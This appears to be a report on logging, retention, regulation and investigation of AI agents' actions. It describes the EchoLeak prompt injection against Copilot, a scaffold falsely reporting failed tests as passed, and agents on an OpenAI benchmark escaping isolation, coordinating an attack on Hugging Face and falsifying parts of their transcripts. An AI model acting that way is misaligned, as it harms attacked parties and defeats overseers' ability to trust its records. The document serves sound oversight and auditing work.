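Deciding which software should do the recording is harder. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes recording built into the agent's software from interception at its boundary. Darinor prefers to record in the scaffold, because it assembles the prompt and handles every tool call, and treats a gateway (a program that relays the agent's requests) as a supplement. This is a good reason to expect more detail from the scaffold, since the bank never receives the prompt. But if only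 the scaffold writes the log, nothing independent confirms that the log is accurate. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that produced a record an outsider could check without trusting the scaffold. They used language models to examine the frameworks, and a second model reached the same result for fifteen of the sixteen.

The office can use both methods. The scaffold would write the detailed log, and a separate program would keep a shorter record of what passes between the scaffold, the model and the bank. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic with the model as well as the processes the agent started and the files it changed. The traffic alone was not enough, because a scaffold can also send the model false information. In one experiment, a scaffold reported to the model, and wrote in the log, that failed software tests had passed. The record of model traffic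 contained the same false report, but the record of processes exposed it in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

A gateway can record only what passes through it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a gateway with two agent systems whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. The office would therefore have to make the gateway the only route to the bank, for example by storing the bank login only in the gateway.

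### Tools and proposals of 2026

Halo-record is one of the simplest tools to try. It is a small Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and records its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals (Zorz, 2026). A customer can check the chain of records without the vendor's permission. Kuan says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

A *halo-record* user can also send the number of entries and the latest hash to an outside witness. This can help expose the deletion of entries that the witness has already counted, but not an action that the software never recorded. The *halo-record* documentation therefore slightly overstates the method's reach when it presents it as the way to prove completeness.

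*Agent Flight Recorder* has a more elaborate record, with separate fields for the proposed action, the rule used to check it, the approval, the actual call and its effects. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. *aiAuthZ* checks tool calls on a separate computer that the agent has no login for, so its log includes both permitted and refused calls.

| System | Where it records | Published overhead |
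|---|---|---|
| *halo-record* | Inside the agent's software, or from imported logs | None given |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*, from Bindschaedler and colleagues | At each tool call | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| *aiAuthZ*, from Kodathala | Gateway on a separate computer | At most 30 microseconds per decision |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Security checks around each request | About 174 microseconds per request with one tool call |
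| Ledger of Dai and colleagues | Between scaffold and model, and around the agent's processes | Storage of 1.08 to 2.78 times the original records |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show which system is fastest. For comparison, plain logging in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues took 20.3 microseconds and used 272 bytes per event. The tests mostly used artificial workloads. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software prepared a blockchain entry. Even that is much shorter than a model call of several seconds, so the delay is a poor reason to leave out a hash chain.

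The tools also use different formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with hash chaining and optional signatures, which would let one program check logs from many agents. The proposal is still an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

### How long providers keep their copies

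Records of an incident may be gone by the time someone needs them. Kuan told Zorz in an interview that investigators could retrieve only some of the logs of an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face.

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. Both periods still appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which covers its business products. Anthropic may also keep automated safety scores for flagged content for up to seven years. The 30-day default applies to customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, and Darinor gives the same default for OpenAI's equivalent service.

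For the 14 September payment, a copy kept for 30 days would be deleted by 14 October, perhaps before the real supplier sent a reminder. The two-year period probably wouldn't help, because the vendor would have little reason to suspect misuse when an agent pays a convincing fake invoice on behalf of an honest customer.

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor keeps even less. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company does not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. However, OpenAI warns developers that some features may still store data they need to work. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse.

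These terms changed several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models on 9 June. Banks, law firms and health-care providers objected, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). In September Anthropic let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero retention and announced a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. In both, the customer controls the stored content and investigates alerts. The customer must also provide the staff for this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

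A zero-retention contract protects the supplier's data, but it leaves the office with no copies from the model provider to check its records against. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their ledger exactly. If the operator had rewritten those entries, the copies would have revealed the change. Without such copies, an office can still deposit hashes with its accountant, who learns nothing about the content of the messages, but the hashes prove only that the office hasn't changed its records since the deposit.

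Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and choosing longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things through someone's account. It makes sense to base the period on how long a mistake might go unnoticed. Unless the law requires longer, the office could keep logs of sorted newsletters for 30 days and logs of payments for 13 months, so that the payment logs are still available for an annual audit.

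Storage costs matter more to providers than to a small office. At about four bytes per token, the 2.55 million tokens of prompts from a 50-step run take up roughly 10 megabytes. A small office with 300 such runs a month would need about 3 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. A provider with a million runs a day would add about 10 terabytes daily before removing repeated text.

### What privacy costs a reviewer

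Privacy is a better reason than cost to keep less data. The payment logs contain sole traders' bank details, the names of employees and the full text of emails, in which a supplier might mention an illness to explain a late invoice. They may also contain confidential prices. A complete log kept for years would be valuable to a thief.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more personal data for longer, and advises organisations to protect only important records from tampering. For the office, these would be the transfers, the approvals and the messages that led to them. Zhao likewise recommends that the second record include only the fields needed to check a claim. For example, a gateway that confirms transfers needs the account and the amount but not the email.

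*Halo-record* removes sensitive text before writing an entry. It stores a hash of the values and a summary without common patterns of secrets and personal data, so nobody can steal the full text from the log. But if the software removes the account number, a reviewer can't read where the money went. Pattern matching can also miss a name or an illness in an ordinary sentence. The office should keep passwords out of the log entirely, but for payments it would be better to store the full account number and redact the copies it shares. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest using redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones.

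A pseudonym stands in for the same name or number every time it appears. If "account A" appears in both the email and the transfer, a reviewer can follow it from one agent to the next without knowing the account number. Matching it to the bank's log requires the key that links pseudonyms to real accounts, which the office should store separately. A plain hash makes a poor pseudonym for short values, because a program can quickly hash every possibility, such as every amount up to 5,000 euros to the cent, and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this. Even good pseudonyms don't guarantee anonymity, because a date and an unusual amount may be enough to identify a supplier.

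With tiered access, people see only as much of the log as their work requires:

| Reader | Access | What the reader can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Times, tools and errors | Which payment went wrong |
| Internal auditor | Amounts, checks and approvals, with pseudonyms | Whether "account A" belongs to the supplier |
| Incident investigator | Full entries for the runs under investigation | Whether other runs show the same pattern |

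Restricting access by run slows investigations, because an investigator who finds a link to another run has to request more access. The office should name someone who can approve these requests quickly and keep a log of who read which records.

Redaction and deletion can conflict with a hash chain, because removing text from a stored entry changes its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by chaining short records that contain only a hash of the full content. They encrypt the content separately, with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that the decrypted text matches the chain.

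The office can then delete content while leaving the chain intact. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted content but keeps the log's rows. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator can destroy keys instead. Destroying the key to one event is not enough, because the software can derive it again from the key for the whole batch. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, and presumably also deal with the master secret that generates it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would count as erasure under European data protection law.

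After such a deletion, a reviewer could still confirm that the payment agent called make_transfer at 10:32:11 on 14 September and that nobody has changed the remaining entry. But the account number would be gone, so the reviewer could not link the transfer to the fraudulent email. The office should suspend routine deletion of related records, including the logs of the invoice agent and the coordinator, as soon as someone reports a wrong payment.

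## What laws and standards require

The purchasing office can decide how long to keep its payment logs, because no AI law sets a period for an agent that pays invoices. Tax and accounting rules apply whether a clerk or an agent makes the payment, but they cover invoices and accounting entries, not prompts, tool definitions or messages between agents.

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires such records, but its most detailed duties cover only some uses of AI. Australia and Singapore have published more detailed guidance specifically on agents, though it has much less legal force.

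### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 analysis, explains that lawmakers chose a broad definition of AI systems so that they would not have to revise it each time the technology changed. Agents fall under that definition. The duty to keep records depends mostly on whether a system is high-risk.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act with the changes of July 2026. An agent can be high-risk for either of two reasons:

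- **Product:** it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.
- **Use:** its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The purchasing office's agents are not high-risk, however much money they move, because paying suppliers is not on the list. An agent that assessed the creditworthiness of sole traders would be high-risk, because sole traders are individuals. So would an agent that assigned work to the office's clerks based on their behaviour.

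A system with a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts job applications to a common format. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. A developer who relies on the exception for an agent must still document its risk assessment before release, register the agent in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request.

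In May 2026 the European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, intended purpose decides a system's classification under the draft, and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. A passage that Enzai quotes applies this to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" for a high-risk purpose.

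Suppose a company uses three agents to hire staff. One reads applications, another ranks the applicants and the third sends invitations. Under the draft, all three would form one high-risk system, so the documentation would have to cover even the agent that only sends invitations.

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines. It extended the consultation on its draft to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy. The guidelines are not law, but authorities will use them as their starting point.

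A deployer can also take on the duties of a high-risk system's developer (which the Act calls the "provider") by changing a system's purpose. The purchasing office would do so if it rented a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants. The original developer would have to supply technical documentation and a list of known failures, unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the office could have to document an agent it knows little about.

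### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before releasing the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, versions, and interaction with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems |
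| Design | Architecture, main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind them |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| Testing | Methods, data, measures, test logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Oversight and limits | Measures for human oversight, expected accuracy, foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime, including those the developer planned in advance |

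The Act does not generally regulate tests before release, but their results and logs still belong in the documentation. The assumptions may be just as useful to a reviewer. If the payment agent were high-risk, its documentation would have to include the finance manager's assumption that every invoice shows the supplier's correct account number.

Annex IV is less clear about an agent's tools. It mentions third-party tools only where it covers how the developer built the system. The tools an agent calls while it works would come under the requirements to describe the system's architecture and its interaction with outside software. A developer could perhaps meet both with a diagram showing, for example, a connection to a bank, without storing any tool definitions.

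The deployer receives a shorter document, the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could lead to risks. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. This explanation would help an office that has bought its agents and doesn't know what they record.

The developer also needs written procedures for testing, record-keeping and managing changes, in proportion to the company's size. Small and medium-sized companies may complete the technical documentation using a simplified form, which the Commission must provide. The July amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

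### Automatic logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow for the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and deployer monitor the system in use.

A substantial modification is a change that the developer did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This part of the rule is relevant to agents because an agent can load a new tool definition without a new release. A log that includes these definitions could show when the agent's abilities changed.

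Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search a crowd for particular faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not mention prompts, tool arguments, approvals or reasoning traces.

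This leaves room for logs with very little detail. With OpenTelemetry's default fields, a trace records a transfer automatically but leaves out the account and the amount. Such a trace would probably not be enough to identify a risky payment, but the article's wording does not settle the question. The article also does not require a hash chain or a second record from outside the agent.

### How long to keep the records

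The AI Act sets much longer periods for descriptions than for logs:

| Record | Who keeps it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (Article 18) | Developer | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Developer and deployer, each for the logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
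| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 54) | EU representative of a developer based outside the EU | 10 years after the model goes on the market |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they keep under financial services law.

If the payment agent were high-risk, the office would have to keep the log of 14 September for at least six months, until 14 March. The real supplier would probably have complained by then, but an annual audit might take place after the log had been deleted. The reviewer could still read years of documentation on the agent's capabilities, but would have no record of what it did. The six-month minimum is more useful for finding faults soon after they occur than for reconstructing an old decision.

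The weakness of the 10-year period is that it starts when the developer releases the system, so it could end while customers are still using the agent.

The rule on logs covers only logs that the developer or deployer controls, which often excludes some of the records an investigation needs. Neither controls the bank's log, and they may not control the model vendor's copies. The office can therefore comply with the Act even if the vendor deletes its copies early.

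The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, can order companies under its supervision to keep all data and documents it needs to check compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, introduced this power. An order protects only logs that still exist when the office issues it.

### Tool providers and other agents under the AI Act

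Article 25 comes closest to imposing a duty on tool providers. The developer of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for it must sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could, for example, require a bank to announce changes to its payment server and provide its logs.

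The European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duty does not apply to tools, other than general-purpose models, offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many MCP servers are open-source, so a developer may have no contractual right to any information from their maintainers.

A written agreement is also hard to arrange when agents find each other as they work. An agent could read the A2A Agent Card of another company's agent, choose a listed skill and send that agent a task within seconds. If the first agent is part of a high-risk system, its developer would probably have to limit it to working with agents from companies that have already signed an agreement.

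The Act also defines foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction between AI systems, and developers must consider it when assessing risks. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. These rules require developers to plan for other agents and describe the connections, but do not require developers to keep the messages the agents exchange.

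### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, which most current agents use, have separate duties. According to the text Osborne Clarke provides, they must document how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this documentation to authorities on request. They must also give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, explaining its capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to comply with the Act.

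Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't need to provide either set of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm.

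These duties have applied since August 2025, so they are the part of the Act most likely to produce records for the purchasing office today. Like model cards, though, these records describe only the model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk, but calls its own views on agents preliminary.

### The new dates

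The *Digital Omnibus on AI* entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems just before the first of them were due to apply on 2 August. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules partly because technical standards and the national bodies that assess systems were behind schedule.

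Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that puts a hiring agent into service in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years if it makes no significant design changes. Since developers often replace an agent's model or add tools, the company would need a good change log to show that the exemption still applied. The Act does not specify whether a new model alone is a significant change.

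The amendment also added "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise. This does not change what an agent's developer must record.

### Australia's addendum

The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), is the most detailed official text on agents' records discussed here. The DTA describes it as best-practice guidance and expects government agencies to apply it with the main standard. It does not bind private companies, although an agency could write the addendum's criteria into a contract.

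The addendum distinguishes criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet:

| Criterion | Strength | Records it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Human accountability | Must | Documents that let a reviewer trace accountability back to an agent's actions |
| 1.3 Explanation of decisions | Must | Reasoning, and data about the agents while they run |
| 2.1 Memory | Should | Rules on storage and deletion; prompts, inputs and outputs throughout the workflow |
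| 3.3 Unique identity for each agent | Must | Roles, responsibilities, login details and access rights |
| 3.5 Choice of tools | Should | List of all tools, interfaces and protocols; approvals for high-impact tools |
| 4.1 Data exchange between agents | Must | Audit logs |
| 6.1–6.4 Evaluation | Must | Results for agents, tools, environment and memory |
| 8.1 Monitoring | Must | Sequences of actions and interactions between agents |
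| 8.2 Central oversight | Should | Audit trails and compliance reports |

Some of the records that the DTA lists under a "must" heading are optional. On accountability, the DTA introduces the details with "This may include", so the traceable documents are an example of how to comply. The same is true of audit logs for data exchange in criterion 4.1. An agency must make the exchange secure and reliable, but it could argue that it had done so without logging each message.

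The DTA's criterion on identity requires each agent to have its own role and access privileges, and lists proper login details under "This includes". The payment agent would probably fail this criterion because it uses the finance manager's login.

The criterion on tools only recommends ("should") that agencies list them. This seems too weak, because an agency can hardly judge whether an agent has the right level of access without knowing which tools it can call. An agency that properly meets the identity criterion will have to list most of the tools anyway. The criterion on tools also advises agencies to specify how each agent may use them and to give agents only the tools they need.

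The DTA's broadest advice on logging appears in its guidance on memory, where a reader looking for rules on logs could easily miss it. The DTA recommends capturing all information needed for record-keeping, including prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs at every stage. If the purchasing office were a government agency that followed this advice, its records would contain both the invoice agent's warning and the coordinator's summary, which omitted the word "unverified". This advice, too, uses "should", so it is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

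The DTA's evaluation criteria require agencies to measure each agent's success rate, check that tools return consistent responses and repeat the validation periodically. The DTA also wants agencies to assess whether people can trace the system's decisions. The criteria do not explicitly require agencies to keep transcripts, so a later reviewer may have only the scores.

Agencies must monitor continuously. The DTA's examples of what to monitor include unauthorised use of tools, conflicts between agents, and changes in permissions or memory. Monitoring does not necessarily leave a record, so an agency also needs to follow the advice on record-keeping.

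The addendum gives no retention period in months or years, and agencies have to define retention periods for an agent's memory themselves. When they retire an agent, the DTA requires them to remove or repurpose its tools and logs properly. An agency that switched off a faulty agent and cleared its logs the same day could destroy the evidence of the fault. Before clearing logs, an agency should check whether an investigation or the law on government records requires it to keep them.

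The DTA also calls for auditable reasoning logs to support human review, although such logs may omit the real cause of an action.

### Singapore, Berkeley, NIST and ISO/IEC

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary. IMDA published it in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions, giving agents identities that can be traced to someone accountable, and monitoring agents after release. It also advises asking suppliers for logs, which is particularly useful to a small deployer. The framework does not replace existing law, so a company remains responsible for what its agents do.

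The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026, is also voluntary. It adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to agents, including the risks of several agents working together. Organisations could use it to decide which risks to document and monitor, but they would still need a technical format for their logs.

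NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on agent standards through CAISI, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. The paper, which creates no requirements, invited comments on how agents could log their actions in a verifiable, tamper-proof way and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

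The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies can have an outside body certify that they follow it. No general law requires this, but a customer can demand it in a contract. The standard's controls include technical documentation, information about the data and tools behind a system, and event logs at least while the system is in use. These controls were not designed around agents that choose tools and delegate tasks.

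ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems, reached the draft stage in 2025. It is voluntary, but it could still be important because Article 12 of the AI Act is brief and developers need a practical way to comply with it. Companies that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU has formally recognised the standard for that purpose.

### Comparison and gaps

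| Text | Whom it binds | Main records | Retention | Tools and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, automatic logs | 10 years for documentation, at least six months for logs | Agreements with suppliers; description of connections |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers, since August 2025 | Training, testing and evaluation of the model | 10 years for representatives of developers outside the EU | Information for companies that build on the model |
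| Australia's addendum | Government agencies, as guidance | Accountability, evaluation, monitoring, memory | No fixed period | Tool list is a "should"; logs of exchanges are an example |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; voluntary | Permissions, identities, monitoring | No fixed period | Limits on tools; logs from suppliers |
| Berkeley's profile | Nobody; voluntary | Risks and measures against them | No fixed period | Risks from several agents |
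| NIST's concept paper | Nobody; early proposal | Verifiable logs, as an open question | None | Identity and authorisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Technical documentation, event logs | Organisation decides | General rules on tools and suppliers |

The largest gap is in work that passes from one organisation to another. If the purchasing office rents its payment agent from a company abroad, none of these texts would require both companies to store each message, use a common task identifier and share their logs with each other after a wrong payment. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to this payment, and the Australian text doesn't bind either company.

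If the use were high-risk, the situation would be only partly better. Each company that counts as a developer or deployer would have to keep the logs under its control, but the Act does not require the companies' logs to share an identifier. The agreement under Article 25 must give the developer what it needs to comply with the Act, which may be less than an investigator needs to trace one task. The DTA suggests defining accountability for data that flows to and from external agents, but again only as an example.

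Outside high-risk uses, none of the texts sets a common retention period for the two companies' logs, so the companies have to set one in their contract.

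## How investigators and auditors use the records

An incident investigator needs a list of possible causes and records that could rule them out. Without the list, the investigator may be tempted to stop at the first mistake in the log. In the purchasing office, they would then probably blame the payment agent, because it made the transfer.

### Three kinds of causes

Ezell and colleagues drew up such a list for agents by adapting methods from other industries. Aviation investigators, for example, look for causes at four levels: the organisation's practices, supervision, the conditions before the accident, and the unsafe act itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three kinds:

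- **System factors** come from how the developer trained and built the agent, so they stay the same across tasks. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool that stops working or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. It may miss an input, misjudge what the input means, choose a poor course of action or carry out a good one badly.

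Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that a reviewer can observe in an agent's output, without assuming that agents think as people do. One of their examples is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It fails at observation if it overlooks code that already does part of the job, and it makes a poor decision if it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.

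An incident can have causes of all three kinds, and different people may be able to fix them. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking data, the developer can filter inputs better and the deployer can block the site.

Ezell and colleagues also match each record to the kinds of causes it can help identify:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
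|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffold logs, code, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompt, outside information, details of tools | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning trace, the model's outputs and actions, timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings, access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row mainly helps investigators reproduce the incident. The second row seems too strict, because a reviewer can't conclude that an agent overlooked a warning without knowing whether the warning was in its prompt. The user's prompt and the outside information therefore also help identify cognitive errors.

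The three kinds of causes also have no separate category for organisation and supervision, which aviation treats as levels of their own. The finance manager's assumption that every invoice carries the right account number would appear, at best, as a missing check in the scaffold. An office using this list should add a heading for the decisions of the people who approved and supervised the agent.

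### What EchoLeak left undecided

In 2025, security researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the report.

Ezell and colleagues tried to explain EchoLeak using public information. They could name a cause of each kind but couldn't fully explain any of them. Copilot's scaffold neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving, but outsiders don't know enough about its design to tell why. The attack also depended on an email reaching an inbox that Copilot could read, and public accounts give little detail about which emails would have worked. The model may have misclassified the hidden instructions as a request from the user, or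 it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

The right fix depends on why the model followed the instructions in the email. If it confused the email with the user's request, clearer labels on outside text might solve the problem. If it recognised the attack and complied anyway, labels would probably achieve little, and the model might need different training.

Investigators would need the email, the prompts that Copilot's scaffold built from it, the outputs and the reasoning trace. They would also need documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's repair, to judge whether the repair removed the cause or only blocked the emails the researchers had tried.

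Public incident databases have the same problem on a larger scale, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. One database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias". That label doesn't show whether the bias came from, for instance, poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Developers have the logs to find out but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, little incentive to share their findings. Regulators can demand the records but may lack the expertise to analyse them.

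### Reconstructing the wrong payment

Suppose the real supplier sends the purchasing office a reminder on 20 October, five weeks after the payment. The model vendor has already deleted its copies, but the office has kept its own. A reviewer starts with the money and works backwards:

| Record | Finding | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's record and supplier database | The money went to the account ending in 4471, which is not the supplier's account in the database | The office paid the account it had on file |
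| Payment agent's log | Run 8841 contains the bank's reference number, and the account is the same in the model's request and the scaffold's call | The finance manager made the transfer herself, or the scaffold changed the account |
| Scaffold's check | The amount was below 5,000 euros | The limit failed |
| Fingerprint and stored tool definitions | Configuration 12, as in the tests | Someone had changed the prompt, code or tools |
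| Memory records | No agent had retrieved the account number | An old note supplied it |
| Task sent to the payment agent | "The supplier's account", with no warning | The payment agent ignored a warning in the task |
| Message from the invoice agent | "Ending in 4471, unverified" | The invoice agent failed to notice the change |
| Coordinator's stored prompt | Contains the word "unverified" | The coordinator's scaffold cut the word |

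Each of these conclusions is only as reliable as the record behind it. The transfer is the most certain because the bank recorded it independently. Investigators can't tell from the fingerprint whether the vendor had replaced the model.

The remaining explanation is that the coordinator's model received the warning and left it out. If its system prompt asked for "a one-line payment task" and didn't mention warnings, the vague prompt is a system factor, and the model's failure to treat "unverified" as important is a cognitive error. The fraudulent email and a login that let the agent pay any account in Europe are contextual factors. The payment agent also made an error by not looking up the supplier's bank details.

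The older records suggest that the office contributed to the incident. The payment agent's capability record had entries for "no rule for new accounts" and "changed bank details not tested", and the decision record contained the assumption that invoices carry the correct account number. A reader of these records could have seen that the office had left a gap without predicting this particular fraud.

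Now suppose that neither agent had stored the invoice agent's message. The reviewer would have the email, the coordinator's task and the transfer, but could not tell from them whether the invoice agent never gave a warning, the coordinator dropped it, or software between them lost it. The payment agent's log would be identical in all three cases.

The office would then probably blame the invoice agent, because that agent had read the email. It might rewrite the agent's prompt and test it with changed accounts, while the coordinator kept dropping warnings. The invoice agent's reasoning trace might show that it had noticed the new account, but not that it had told the coordinator.

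Even complete records leave some questions unanswered. The office still doesn't know who sent the email or why the coordinator's model left out one particular word. It would have to repeat the step to find out whether the warning would have stopped the payment agent.

The reviewer should also search the coordinator's other runs for warnings that it received but left out of its next message. If the coordinator drops most warnings, the fault is common, and the wrong payment was only the first resulting error to cause a complaint. If it has dropped only one in several hundred, the fault is rare.

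### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The purchasing office case involves three agents and one wrong payment. In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its premises for six days. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to stay for two days in July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data.

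The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces. They recovered the messages by sorting and reassembling 1.2 million entries. The transcripts included start and end times for each run but not times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when those actions happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

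How someone selects transcripts can determine what a reviewer finds. OpenAI assembled the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A search like this is good at finding more of what investigators already know about. For the final visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected only because the agent had used the message board and had run during the relevant week.

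To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is close to the limit of what the sample can support, because even a perfect result from 100 messages would be consistent with a true share as low as about 96%. Many transcripts also lacked short passages, which lowered the estimated coverage of the agents' activity on the board to a little over 90%.

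Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out undetected changes. METR has since argued in its *Updates* that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Reading with the help of AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Three people could not have read even one such transcript each in the time they had.

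They therefore had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, pick out important passages and write reports. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

The investigators read selected passages themselves and found that the agents had made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive.

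Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created another problem, because the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but doubted that they would have detected any. It would have been useful to have a different developer's model review at least a sample of the records as well. That model could have made mistakes too, but it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

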